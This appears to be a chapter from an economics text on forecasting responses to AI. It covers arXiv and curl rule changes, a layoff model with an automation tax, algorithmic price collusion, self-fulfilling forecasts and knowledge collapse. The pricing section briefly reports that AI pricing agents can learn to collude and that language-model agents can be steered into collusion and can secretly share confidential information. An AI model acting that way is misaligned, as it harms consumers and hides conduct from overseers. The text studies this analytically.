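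Politics also affects the form of the rule. In the table of options, the fee preserves all 100 grants and uses few hours, yet NIH, arXiv and curl all chose something else. Stenberg's objections show why. Collecting a fee takes work that the model leaves out, and refusing people who cannot pay conflicts with many institutions' purpose. Caps have opponents too. Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv has tied how much science it publishes to how much time its volunteers have, instead of to how much science people do.

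Law and outside rules remove some options, so an analyst can at least rule those out. curl's maintainers discussed dismissing all minor flaws, but flaws receive numbers in an international catalogue called CVE, and if curl refused to number a real one, someone else could do so on appeal. A court that receives more AI-drafted filings from people without lawyers has even less freedom. It cannot close for July, and American federal courts can waive filing fees for people who cannot afford them.

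Rule changes tend to cluster because institutions imitate each other. Several other software projects copied curl's July pause, since a precedent lowers F for everyone who follows. But institutions under similar pressure can choose different rules at the same time. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, had both announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. Schools have no equivalent of a submission count, so an outsider cannot easily tell how close another district is to acting.

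Forecasters have few cases to learn from, and those cases may be misleading. According to figures that curl obtained from HackerOne, the number of reports to comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. An analyst who generalised from curl in 2025 would have forecast a crisis at those projects too early. According to Stenberg's weekly summary of 11 April 2026, more than twenty projects had told him that they were receiving more reports of decent quality. Institutions that change their rules also attract more attention than those that absorb the extra work, so a collection of documented cases will make rule changes look more common than they are.

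Trivedi and colleagues describe people's and institutions' adaptations to AI as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", and arXiv's record fits this description. In late 2025, an analyst could have predicted further restrictions with some confidence, but had little basis for predicting an endorsement rule in January, a ban in May and a cap in October. A useful forecast would therefore assign a high probability to some restriction within a year and divide that probability among the possible forms. It should also allow for the rule to change again. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools, and Stenberg warns that public reporting may not be curl's last step.

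## Forecasting competition between firms that adopt AI

Competing firms each decide whether to adopt AI, but part of the effect of each firm's decision falls on its rivals. A forecast that multiplies one firm's gain by the number of firms ignores these externalities and can be badly wrong. The externalities matter both for how many workers firms replace and for what prices they charge.

### A model of layoffs

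Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers with AI and lose sales because laid-off workers spend less. N identical firms sell in one sector. Each has L tasks, all done by people at first, and firm i automates a share αᵢ of them. Its choice depends on:

- s = w − c, the saving on each automated task, where w is the wage and c the cost of the AI.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, the spending the sector loses per automated task. Workers replace a share η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and spend a share λ of their income in the sector.
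- k, the integration friction. Automating a share α costs ½kα² per task the firm has, so each further task is harder to automate than the last.

All firms make the same amount and sell it at the same price, so they share any loss of sales equally. Write ᾱ for the average automation rate. Compared with a world where nobody automates, firm i's profit per task changes by

sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − ½kαᵢ²

When one firm automates more, the average rises by only 1/N as much, so the firm bears only 1/N of the lost sales. Its best choice is

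α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

The rivals' choices do not appear in this formula, so it gives a dominant strategy. If the firms could choose one rate together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss:

α = (s − ℓ)/k

Neither rate can go below zero or above 100 per cent. The gap between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of competitors. Firms over-automate even if they all foresee the fall in sales, because a firm that holds back gives up its entire saving to prevent a loss that falls mostly on others.

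Suppose AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector and replace 30 per cent of any income they lose, and k equals the wage. Setting the wage w to 1 gives s = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 and ℓ = 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35.

| | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task, as a share of the wage | Workers' income, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative rate | 35% | +6.1% | 76% |
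| Two firms | 52.5% | +4.6% | 63% |
| Ten firms | 66.5% | +1.2% | 53% |
| Very many firms | close to 70% | close to 0 | 51% |

In a trial where only one of the ten firms automated 66.5 per cent of its tasks, that firm's profit would rise by 22 per cent of a wage per task, because its rivals' workers would still be spending as before. Once all ten adopt, the gain falls to 1.2 per cent.

The size of the problem depends heavily on η. If workers replace 80 per cent of their lost income instead of 30, ℓ falls to 0.10 and the cooperative rate rises to 60 per cent, while firms in a market with very many competitors still automate about 70 per cent. The profit they lose by failing to cooperate shrinks from 6.1 to 0.5 per cent of a wage per task. Because firms behave almost identically in the two cases, an analyst cannot tell from automation rates alone whether there is too much automation, and would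 also need to measure what happens to the incomes of laid-off workers.

Easier integration, meaning a lower friction k, can make the problem worse before removing it. With very many firms, if k falls to 0.7, every firm automates everything while the cooperative rate is 50 per cent, so the gap widens from 35 to 50 percentage points. If k falls to 0.35, full automation is also the cooperative choice and the gap disappears.

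Removing the friction does not help if AI saves less than the spending it destroys. Suppose k is zero, AI costs 60 per cent of the wage, workers spend all their income in the sector and displaced workers recover none of their lost income. Automating a task then saves the firm 0.4 of the wage and costs the sector the whole wage in lost spending. With two firms, each bears half of that loss, which is more than the saving, so neither automates. With three, each bears only a third, so all three replace all their workers and end up worse off by 0.6 of the wage per task. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's dominant strategy leads to an outcome that is worse for all of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the prospect of this outcome can keep a third firm from entering the market.

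### The case for an automation tax

A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task charges a firm for the loss it imposes on its rivals. With ten firms, the tax is 31.5 per cent of a wage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare it with five other policies. In the ten-firm example, their formulas give:

| Policy | Firms automate | Cooperative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
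| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 52.5% (members), 66.5% (others) | 35% |
| Retraining raises income replacement from 30 to 50% | 67.5% | 45% |
| Automation tax | 35% | 35% |

A basic income goes to everyone, employed or not, so it adds the same amount to sales no matter how many people a firm lays off. A profit tax takes the same percentage whatever the firm does, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. When workers receive a firm's profits, they spend only half of them in the sector, and most of that goes to the firm's rivals. Retraining narrows the gap mainly by making automation less harmful, not by reducing it.

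An agreement among five firms to limit automation would raise their profit gain from 1.2 to 2.1 per cent of a wage per task. But the five firms outside the agreement would gain 3.6 per cent, so each firm would rather let others hold back. Firms also cannot easily observe how much their rivals automate, and layoffs are hard to reverse once a firm has broken the agreement.

The original abstract claimed that only the tax could eliminate the excess. The version quoted in August in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (Ganz, 2026) omitted the word "only". (Ganz, a political writer, reads the model as a restatement of Marx's idea that competition coerces firms into undermining the system they depend on.) Both versions state that the other five policies cannot eliminate the excess. Dropping "only" made the claim more accurate, because a subsidy of 31.5 per cent of a wage for each task a human still does would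 reduce the saving from automation as much as the tax would. Retraining could also eliminate the excess, but only if workers replaced all of their lost income.

Scott Santens, an advocate of basic income, argues in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the paper defines basic income as a constant, so it is unsurprising that the policy changes nothing in the model. He thinks a guaranteed income would raise η by giving people time to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job. This is possible, but η could also fall if people used the money to work less. Santens cites research on Alaska's yearly payment to residents, which found no effect on total employment and some increase in part-time work. That evidence makes a large fall in work less likely, but it does not show that laid-off workers would find better-paid jobs. The paper cautions that its result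 does not apply to every kind of basic income.

Santens does support the tax. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (Santens, 2026), he proposes letting firms avoid it by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. In the layoff model, full pay for shorter hours and payments to displaced workers maintain the income that workers spend, but lower prices do not replace a lost wage.

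The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* instead identifies workers' weak bargaining position as the main problem. Bargaining helps in the model, where severance pay worth 20 per cent of a wage per automated task would narrow the gap among ten firms from 31.5 to 22.5 points. It would not close the gap, because the rival firms that lose sales take no part in the bargaining.

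The tax also has a measurement problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax brings a gain, because the lost profit grows with the square of the gap between the actual and best rates of automation. This is true of a tax that is too low, but one that is too high can do more harm than no tax. A government might believe that workers replace 30 per cent of lost income when they really replace 80 per cent. It would then set a tax of 31.5 per cent of a wage, which would hold ten firms to 37.5 per cent automation when the best rate is 60 per cent. The loss would be about six times the loss with no tax. The paper acknowledges that a tax in one country could also push automation abroad.

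### Testing the assumptions

The basic model holds wages fixed, but layoffs should push wages down, which makes AI less attractive. If wages fall by 20 per cent, ten firms automate 47 per cent of tasks instead of 66.5 per cent. Workers as a group gain almost nothing, because fewer lose their jobs but everyone who works earns less. Their total income is 54 per cent of its original level instead of 53 per cent. At the lower wage, the gap between the share of tasks firms automate and the share they would choose together is still 25 percentage points.

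The model also assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. In an extension, they spend part of their profits there. If they spent half, as workers do with their wages, ten firms would automate 63.6 per cent of tasks, almost the same share as before. But the extension still assumes that none of what firms pay AI suppliers and integration contractors is spent in the sector. If those recipients also spent half of it there, everyone who received money from sales would spend the same share in the sector. A layoff would then change who spends the money but not the total, and the case for the tax would disappear.

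This is a version of Say's law, an old argument that production generates income for somebody who is likely to spend it. MacDonell, an analyst quoted by Finviz, used it against a similar scenario from the firm Citrini Research. The income does go to someone, but the recipients may have different spending habits. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) follows earlier research in assuming that rich households spend about one cent of each additional dollar of wealth. Even that small a fraction can matter when share prices rise a lot. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks stock-market wealth has so far supported spending more than investment in AI has, and considers both fragile.

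New tasks enter the model only through η. If laid-off workers moved into jobs that paid 20 per cent more, η would be 1.2 and each layoff would increase the sector's sales. Ten firms would then automate 71 per cent of tasks, below the cooperative rate of 80 per cent, so the right policy would be a subsidy for automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because past studies found that displaced workers have large and lasting earnings losses. But those studies follow the people who lost their jobs, while a sector's sales depend on everyone's income, including that of new workers hired for new tasks. The studies may therefore underestimate η for this purpose.

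Treating the economy as a single sector overstates the gap, because few workers spend half their income on what their own industry sells. If they spent 2 per cent, ℓ would be 0.014 and the gap less than 1.4 points. According to the paper, a single sector also understates the harm, because most of the lost spending would hit firms in other industries. A forecast therefore has to cover the whole economy, including the central bank.

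Fornaro and Wolf built a model of this kind. In their example, AI gradually raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital from 40 to 43 per cent, and raises potential output by 10 per cent. If the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output falls to 0.40/0.43 of its initial level, a drop of 7 per cent, and workers' consumption falls by about 12 per cent. If the bank instead maintains full employment, output grows towards its new potential, and workers' consumption falls at first but eventually rises above its initial level.

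The same technology can thus produce a slump or a boom, depending on the central bank, which the layoff model leaves out. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, but they see limits to what the bank can do. Keeping everyone employed may at first require inflation, because real wages have to fall and employers rarely cut nominal pay. Later, weak spending by workers could require interest rates below zero. They recommend employment subsidies, which lower firms' labour costs and support workers' incomes. MacDonell thought the United States was far from the point where interest-rate cuts stop working.

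The basic model also assumes that firms produce as much as before and cut their prices until everything sells, so the "lost" sales are lost revenue, not unsold goods. Buyers whose income comes from outside the sector get more for their money, but neither the firms' profits nor the workers' incomes include that benefit. The omission matters more when AI also raises output. Suppose an automated task yields 20 per cent more than a human one, and sales before AI were worth 1.2 wages per task. Each of ten firms would then automate 81 per cent of its tasks to take business from the others, while the cooperative rate would stay at 35 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, because all the firms automate more and none gains on the others. But the cooperative rate stays the same only because it is calculated in money. The paper acknowledges that buyers get more goods for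 each dollar and that better AI may make people better off overall.

### Jobs and spending in 2026

Many employers attribute layoffs to AI, but their stated reasons are weak evidence that AI caused them. Technology companies laid off over 100,000 people in 2025 and cited AI as a main reason in more than half of the cases, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 workers in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to follow within a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested in May that technology companies might be reversing an earlier hiring binge and telling investors what they want to hear.

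The wider figures from the spring showed no sign of a slump. Unemployment was 4.3 per cent in March, average hourly earnings were stable and demand for software engineers was booming, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The economist Alex Tabarrok went further in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, where he claimed that AI had so far only increased the number of jobs. He noted that the American economy creates roughly 5 million jobs a month and destroys 4.8 million, but those totals do not separate out the effect of AI, so they cannot establish his claim.

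National figures are a poor test of the layoff model. The technology industry's 100,000 layoffs in 2025 equal about 2 per cent of the jobs that disappear in a single month, so over-automation in a few industries could easily go unnoticed in national totals. The model also predicts harm only if people lose jobs faster than they find comparable ones.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a more specific test, looking for industries where profits fall while firms replace many workers with AI. The effect should be strongest in industries with many competitors. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and banks' back offices. Falling profits alone would not be enough evidence, since competition can also make firms pass cost savings on to customers through lower prices. An analyst would need to show that sales fell because laid-off workers had less to spend, which again requires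 data on their later incomes.

### Algorithms that set prices

Firms struggle to make one another limit layoffs, but they can more easily keep one another from cutting prices. Sellers can see a rival's price and respond within minutes, so the threat of retaliation against anyone who undercuts them can keep prices high.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that pricing algorithms can learn such threats by trial and error. Their algorithms used reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats whatever has earned it the most. Later research found that users can steer language-model agents towards collusion with prompts, and that these agents can secretly share confidential information. Collina and colleagues also cite three field studies, published between 2021 and 2024, that link pricing algorithms to higher prices in real markets.

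Prices can be high even if algorithms have not learned to punish rivals' price cuts. A seller whose algorithm reacts to rivals' prices but is rarely reprogrammed has in effect committed to a strategy, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium, and this can raise prices. Prices may also be high because algorithms use similar models or data and so make similar predictions. These explanations lead to different forecasts. Letting sellers reprogram their algorithms more often could lower prices if commitment is the cause, but would do little if the cause is similar predictions.

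Laboratory experiments suggest that prices depend on the mix of human and algorithmic sellers. In two of the studies Collina and colleagues review, prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. In a third, prices in mixed markets could fall below those in markets with only human sellers, because the two kinds of seller had trouble coordinating.

### How one human can break collusion

Collina and colleagues give a theoretical explanation of why a human can have such a large effect. In each round of their game, N sellers choose a price between 0 and 1. The seller with the lowest price gets all the customers, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share them. Production costs nothing. If everyone charges 1, each seller earns 1/N per round. AI agents can sustain this price by threatening to charge 0 forever if anyone undercuts them.

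Now one seller switches off the agent and sets prices by hand. The model assumes that this person has no regret relative to the best single fixed price. The seller soon discovers that a slightly lower price wins every customer. The other agents then carry out their threat, and the price falls to 0.

A milder threat leaves the price higher. Suppose ten agents threaten to charge 0.10 instead of 0. A seller who undercuts them earns almost 1 in one round and at most about 0.10 in each later round, which is no more than the seller earned before undercutting. Over a long game that one-round gain hardly matters, so the threat still deters an agent. When a human undercuts anyway, the price settles at about 0.10.

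There is a limit to how high any threat can keep the price. The human cannot earn noticeably more than their agent did, because the agent could have used the same pricing strategy, and in equilibrium it had nothing to gain by switching. If the sellers had shared the profits equally, this caps the human's earnings at about 1/N per round. No regret means that no fixed price p would have earned the human much more than that:

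p × (share of rounds in which all rivals charge more than p) ≤ 1/N

With ten sellers, the rivals' lowest price can therefore exceed 0.5 in at most 20 per cent of rounds. Applying the same limit at every price between 0 and 1 and adding up the results gives an average market price of at most

(1 + ln N)/N

The upper bound on the price is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. The actual price may be much lower, as it is with the harshest threat. Collina and colleagues prove the bound for any seller who had been earning no more than the median profit, and show that it cannot be made substantially lower for large markets.

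A separate result for M humans caps the price at M/eᴹ⁻¹, which is 0.74 for two humans, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. The cap holds for any number of sellers and any strategies the AI agents use, so it is looser than the single-human result in large markets.

Collusion can survive if the agents adapt to who is setting the prices. Collina and colleagues find that the price can then stay high with a human present, however many sellers there are. This is probably because the cap on the human's earnings no longer applies. Agents that can recognise a human can let that person earn more than an AI agent would for the same behaviour, so the other agents have no incentive to copy it.

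An analyst who applies these results to a real market should check how its human sellers behave. A seller who matches the going price has high regret, because a slightly lower price would have won every customer, so the theorem does not cover that seller. Regulators could also examine the algorithms directly. Collina and colleagues cite work that shows prices are fully competitive when every seller meets a stricter version of the no-regret condition, and that proposes audits to check whether sellers meet it.

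The result also means that data from a market with a few remaining human sellers could badly understate prices under full adoption. In a market with nine AI agents and one human, the average price might never exceed 0.33, but it could rise to 1 if the last human adopts an agent. Sellers have little reason to keep pricing by hand. Doing so lowers prices for every customer, but the seller earns nothing from that benefit, and in equilibrium an agent does at least as well for its owner.

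## Why a correct model can stop being correct after deployment

Publishing a correct forecast of how people will behave can make it wrong. Suppose employers will hire 600 people next year to maintain AI systems, and will consider only those who have trained for the work. An agency announces the share of trainees it expects will get these jobs, and the number of people who train is 1,200 times the announced share. If the agency announces 50 per cent, 600 people train and all of them find work. If it announces 100 per cent, 1,200 people train and only half of them find work.

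Write p for the announced rate. The share of trainees who find work is then

R(p) = 600/(1,200p) = 1/(2p)

or 100 per cent if p is below one half. A *fixed point* is a forecast that comes true when somebody publishes it and people react to it. Here it requires p = 1/(2p), so p² = ½ and p is about 71 per cent. At that rate 849 people train, and 600 is 71 per cent of 849. Every other announcement turns out to be wrong.

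An agency that does not know R might announce last year's rate as this year's forecast. If it announced 50 per cent, it would announce 100 the next year, then 50 again, and so on for ever. The same thing can happen in the cobweb model of farm prices, where producers set next year's supply by this year's price. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) gives the condition for the swings to die out. Each year's distance from equilibrium is a fixed multiple of the last, and the swings die out if that multiple is between −1 and 0, repeat for ever at −1 and grow below −1. In the training example, the multiple is −1 near the equilibrium of 71 per cent. If about half of the 849 trainees ignored the forecast, the multiple would be −0.5, and announcing last year's rate would bring the forecast close to 71 per cent within a few years.

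The agency can also find the fixed point by announcing the average of last year's forecast and last year's result. Starting from 50 per cent, it would announce 75, then 70.8, then 70.7. It could also use a prediction market. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) models such a market and shows that its forecasts are close to fixed points if each trader is small.

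### When a correct public forecast exists

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a paper on election polls by Herbert Simon the same year showed that this is too pessimistic. They distinguished private forecasts, which nobody reacts to, from public ones. In a numerical example, people expect a rate of 100 per cent, and a forecasting agency's private forecast of 50 per cent is correct. Publishing that forecast would make it wrong, but a published forecast of 71 per cent would be correct.

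Their proof assumes that the outcome stays within limits and changes continuously with the forecast. It can be pictured as a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the lower left to the upper right. The curve of outcomes starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at some point, so at least one forecast comes true.

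The proof does not show how to find the fixed point. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know how people respond and how far they believe the forecast. Suppose half of the potential trainees ignore the agency and are certain they will find work. The number who train is then 600 + 600p, and the correct forecast is 62 per cent. If the agency thinks everyone believes it and announces 71 per cent, 59 per cent of trainees find work.

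The training forecast is *self-defeating* because announcing a higher rate lowers the actual rate, since people do worse when others make the same choice. Traffic forecasts work the same way. Where people want to do what others do, as in a bank run, a forecast can be *self-fulfilling*. In the earlier example of a shared log of AI errors, a forecast that no firm will join comes true if firms believe it, and so does a forecast that every firm will join. A forecaster whom everyone believes can therefore choose which of the two happens.

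### When behaviour jumps

Critics have questioned whether real reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's conclusion that the 1954 result rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases.

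A single rule can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose an agency forecasts the share of trainees who will find work. 500 people train regardless of the forecast, and if it is at least 75 per cent, the government opens 700 more training places, all of which fill. A forecast below 75 per cent then leaves 500 trainees, who all find work, while a forecast of 75 per cent or more produces 1,200, half of whom find work. If individuals had different cutoffs instead, the number of trainees would change fairly smoothly with the forecast, so a forecaster should look for jumps mainly where an institution acts on a threshold.

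*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can handle a jump in the outcome by randomising. If the agency tosses a coin each year to choose between forecasts of 74.9 and 75 per cent, the actual rate is 100 per cent in half of the years and 50 per cent in the others. The average is 75 per cent, so the forecasts pass any check that treats nearly equal forecasts alike, even though each one is wrong by about 25 percentage points. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn such forecasts from past results without knowing how people respond, and that the error in these checks shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

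Forecasts can also pass such checks when better ones were available. Suppose a careers service's forecasts are entirely self-fulfilling, so that a client it gives a 30 per cent chance of finding work has a 30 per cent chance. If it tells every client 50 per cent, half find work, as forecast, but the forecasts don't show which half. If it told every client 100 per cent, all would find work and its forecasts would be perfect. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match outcomes on average, as the 50 per cent forecasts do, and still have the largest error of any the service could have published.

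### Beliefs that the data never contradict

Suppose the agency settles on a forecast that 71 per cent of trainees will find work, and publishes it every year. Its analyst believes that 849 people will train whatever the agency announces. Every year 849 people do train, so nothing in the records contradicts this. Then employers decide to hire 800 people instead of 600. The analyst divides 800 by 849 and announces 94 per cent, which attracts 1,131 trainees, and 71 per cent of them find work. A forecast of 82 per cent would have come true. Since the rate is the same as in earlier years, the analyst may conclude that the 200 extra jobs made no difference.

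Before the change, the agency was in a *self-confirming equilibrium*, like the person who stops checking an AI's work and so stops seeing its errors. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced this concept in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player makes the best choice given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything the player observes, but the beliefs may be wrong about what would follow a choice that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, because players must also be right about how others would respond to untried choices. The managers of Fort Knox could be in a self-confirming equilibrium if no robber would come even without guards, because they would be wasting money on guards but would not find out as long as they kept them. Similarly, an institution whose scoring rule is performatively stable, as Perdomo and colleagues defined it, may not discover that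 another rule would work better.

More years at 71 per cent would not have corrected the analyst's belief, but an experiment could have. The agency could have published its forecast before enrolment in a random half of the country's regions, and after enrolment in the other half. A difference in enrolment between the two halves would have shown that the forecast was affecting people's choices. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, note that today's policy affects what a policymaker will know later. This is a reason to experiment, and a plan fixed in advance leaves it out.

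### Modelling preferences and technology

Economists' standard remedy is to model the reasons for people's choices. Suppose a job is worth $12,000 to anyone who gets it, and the cost of training varies evenly from zero to $12,000 among 1,200 people. A person trains if 12,000p exceeds their cost, which explains why 1,200p people train. Now the government offers $3,000 towards each person's training, which it has never done before. The number who train becomes 1,200(p + 0.25), and the correct forecast falls to 59 per cent because the subsidy attracts 163 more trainees but creates no jobs. An analyst who had only the old relation, 1,200p, could not have worked this out.

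The case for this remedy is that preferences, such as the value of a job, and technology, such as the cost of training, stay the same when a policy changes. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, makes this argument for DSGE models, which central banks use. These models derive a whole economy's behaviour from preferences, technology and policy rules. Xu argues that where choices depend on what people expect of future policy, more data from the old policy cannot replace solving the model again.

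But AI often changes the technology itself. If an AI tutor halves everyone's training costs, all 1,200 people train and the correct forecast is 50 per cent. The $12,000 depends on how long people expect the job to last, so it isn't a fixed preference either. People may lower that estimate if they see AI learning to do the work. Karten and colleagues raise the same kind of objection to Saez's tax formula, arguing that its elasticity changes with the tax system. An analyst can model these quantities too, but the deeper model will hold other quantities fixed, and those may also change.

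Chatelain and Ralf argue that Lucas overstated how hard it is to measure a policy's effect when the policy reacts to the outcome it is meant to control. They also argue that adding preferences to a model does not solve this measurement problem. For example, if the government offers subsidies only in years when few people want to train, subsidies will coincide with low enrolment in its records, whatever theory the analyst has. Offering subsidies at random would solve the problem.

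Another response is to rely on old estimates only for small changes. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, examines forecasts that use people's measured reactions to past surprises in interest rates. These forecasts are most credible for short, moderate departures from the usual policy, because people still expect that policy to continue. Large, persistent departures in one direction suggest to people that the policy rule has changed. For example, Kitagawa and Martinalli's estimates of the best path for American interest rates in 2006 and 2007 required large surprises in several consecutive quarters, and the public would probably have stopped being surprised.

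By this reasoning, a firm could use last year's records to predict how its staff would react to a week of extra audits, but not to a year of them. Most AI deployments are more like the year of audits, so the argument is more useful for pilots and minor adjustments. Even for a small change, the estimates are uncertain. In Kitagawa and Martinalli's simulations of unannounced policy, policymakers who treated their best estimate as the truth had a typical avoidable loss almost eight times that of policymakers who allowed for the uncertainty.

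### A benchmark with changed policies

Xu's benchmark tests how well purely statistical methods predict an economy after its policy changes. It uses eight simulated economies, with 11 to 230 variables each, and treats each structural model as the truth. Xu trained five kinds of statistical learner, from linear regression to transformers (the type of neural network behind language models), to predict the next quarter under the old policy. Their errors were small, roughly 0.004 to 0.08 relative to the variables' usual variation. Xu then changed the policy. Separately, Xu trained the same learners on an equal amount of data that the structural model generated under many different policies.

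| Policy change | Regression, old-policy data | Regression, many policies | Transformer, old-policy data | Transformer, many policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Stronger reaction to inflation by the central bank | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 5.68 | 0.02 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A carbon tax | 6.69 | 0.11 | 6.91 | 0.31 |
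| Lower costs of starting a firm | 18.88 | 0.03 | 15.11 | 0.30 |

The errors were large where the new policy moved the economy into conditions absent from the old data. The central bank's stronger reaction kept the economy within the range of those data, so even learners with data only from the old policy did fairly well. A forecaster can therefore get some warning of large errors before a deployment by checking whether the new rule would push people into conditions outside the recorded range.

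Structural models generated the benchmark's correct answers, so the benchmark does not show that such models predict real economies better. It also holds preferences and technology fixed, so it cannot test the objection that they shift. The second set of training data covered a range of policies that included those in the test, and Xu did not check whether varied data from a non-structural source would have worked as well. A simplified version of the structural model did worse than a small neural network under extreme shocks. Xu also warns that data from a wrong structural model can be "confidently wrong" about conditions nobody has observed.

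### AI that improves during the forecast period

In the earlier checking game, managers stop auditing once the AI's error rate falls below 3 per cent. Suppose that rate halves every year, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent. In the Nash equilibrium, the share of items with an undetected error falls from 2.4 per cent to 1.8 per cent, then rises to 2.5 per cent in the third year because managers no longer audit. An analyst who extended the trend of the first two years would forecast 1.2 per cent for the third.

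The timing of the measurement also matters, because just after the second improvement staff may still check and audit as often as they did with the older system. If so, undetected errors first fall to 0.9 per cent, then rise to 2.5 per cent as people adjust. Recalibrating the model on the first month's results would make it worse.

This kind of drift appears first in the model's inputs. The firm can measure the error rate of the drafts directly and record which version of the AI produced each one. If people still check as often as the model predicts for a given error rate, the analyst only has to solve the model again with the new rate. If they check less often, their behaviour has changed and the analyst has to estimate it again. Forecasts also last longer if they refer to the AI's error rate instead of a date. "Undetected errors will jump when the AI is wrong in fewer than 3 per cent of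 drafts" stays useful even if progress is faster than expected.

### Actions nobody listed

In an equilibrium, no one can gain by switching to another action in the model, but they may gain from an action the model leaves out. Suppose people start using an AI assistant to pass the employers' entry test without training, and take 200 of the 600 jobs. The agency, unaware of this, forecasts as usual that 71 per cent of trainees will find work. The forecast attracts 849 trainees, but only 400 jobs are left for them, so 47 per cent find work. The correct forecast would have been 58 per cent.

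If the agency tracks only the trainees' success rate, it will see a fall from 71 to 47 per cent and may blame a shortage of jobs. A clearer sign that the model no longer holds is that 200 of the 600 people employers hired had not trained. To find such signs, an analyst can count events that the model implies should never happen, and can keep an "other" category in the records and read the entries. Results that no plausible setting of the model could produce are also a warning.

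Before deployment, the analyst can pay people to look for ways round the rule. In the Kenyan study of phone-based scores, a single survey respondent noticed that a caller could leave the line open all day. The analyst can also estimate how much getting round the rule would be worth. At a forecast of 71 per cent, some trainees spend almost $8,500 on training, so many people have good reason to look for a way to skip the training. The estimate indicates how much probability to reserve for outcomes outside the model, though it can't identify what people will find.

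### Slow loss of skills and shared knowledge

Gradual changes can have sudden effects. Suppose the manager in the checking game commits to auditing 25 per cent of items, and the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of drafts. Workers check everything as long as a check costs them less than 2.5. A check costs 2 at first, but the workers' skills fade with disuse, which raises the cost by 10 per cent a year, to 2.20, 2.42 and then 2.66. For two years no errors get through. In the third year workers stop checking, and 7.5 per cent of items contain an undetected error. The manager could not have seen this coming from the error records, but could have seen the cost rising from the first year by measuring how long each check took.

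*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar process for a whole society. A good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. A doctor, for example, needs to understand both the disease and the patient. When people work to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution online. This benefit to others is an externality, so people ignore it when deciding how much effort to make.

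In the model, AI gives people good advice about their own situation, so they make less effort and add less to general knowledge. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, e each person's effort, I the number of people who share what they learn and λ the amount that effort adds. The next period's precision X′ follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

where Σ² measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. AI does not appear in this equation, because it affects general knowledge only by reducing e.

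General knowledge, X, declines gradually if ε, the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward, is below 4, and collapses if ε is above 4. When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X to the power ε/2. If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people choose falls only to a half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

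Below that line, better AI gradually lowers general knowledge. Above it, a society keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts with more than a certain amount, the tipping point, and otherwise eventually loses it all. Better AI raises the tipping point until, beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses no matter how much the society started with. More accurate AI therefore makes people better off up to a point and then worse off, while better sharing of what people learn always helps.

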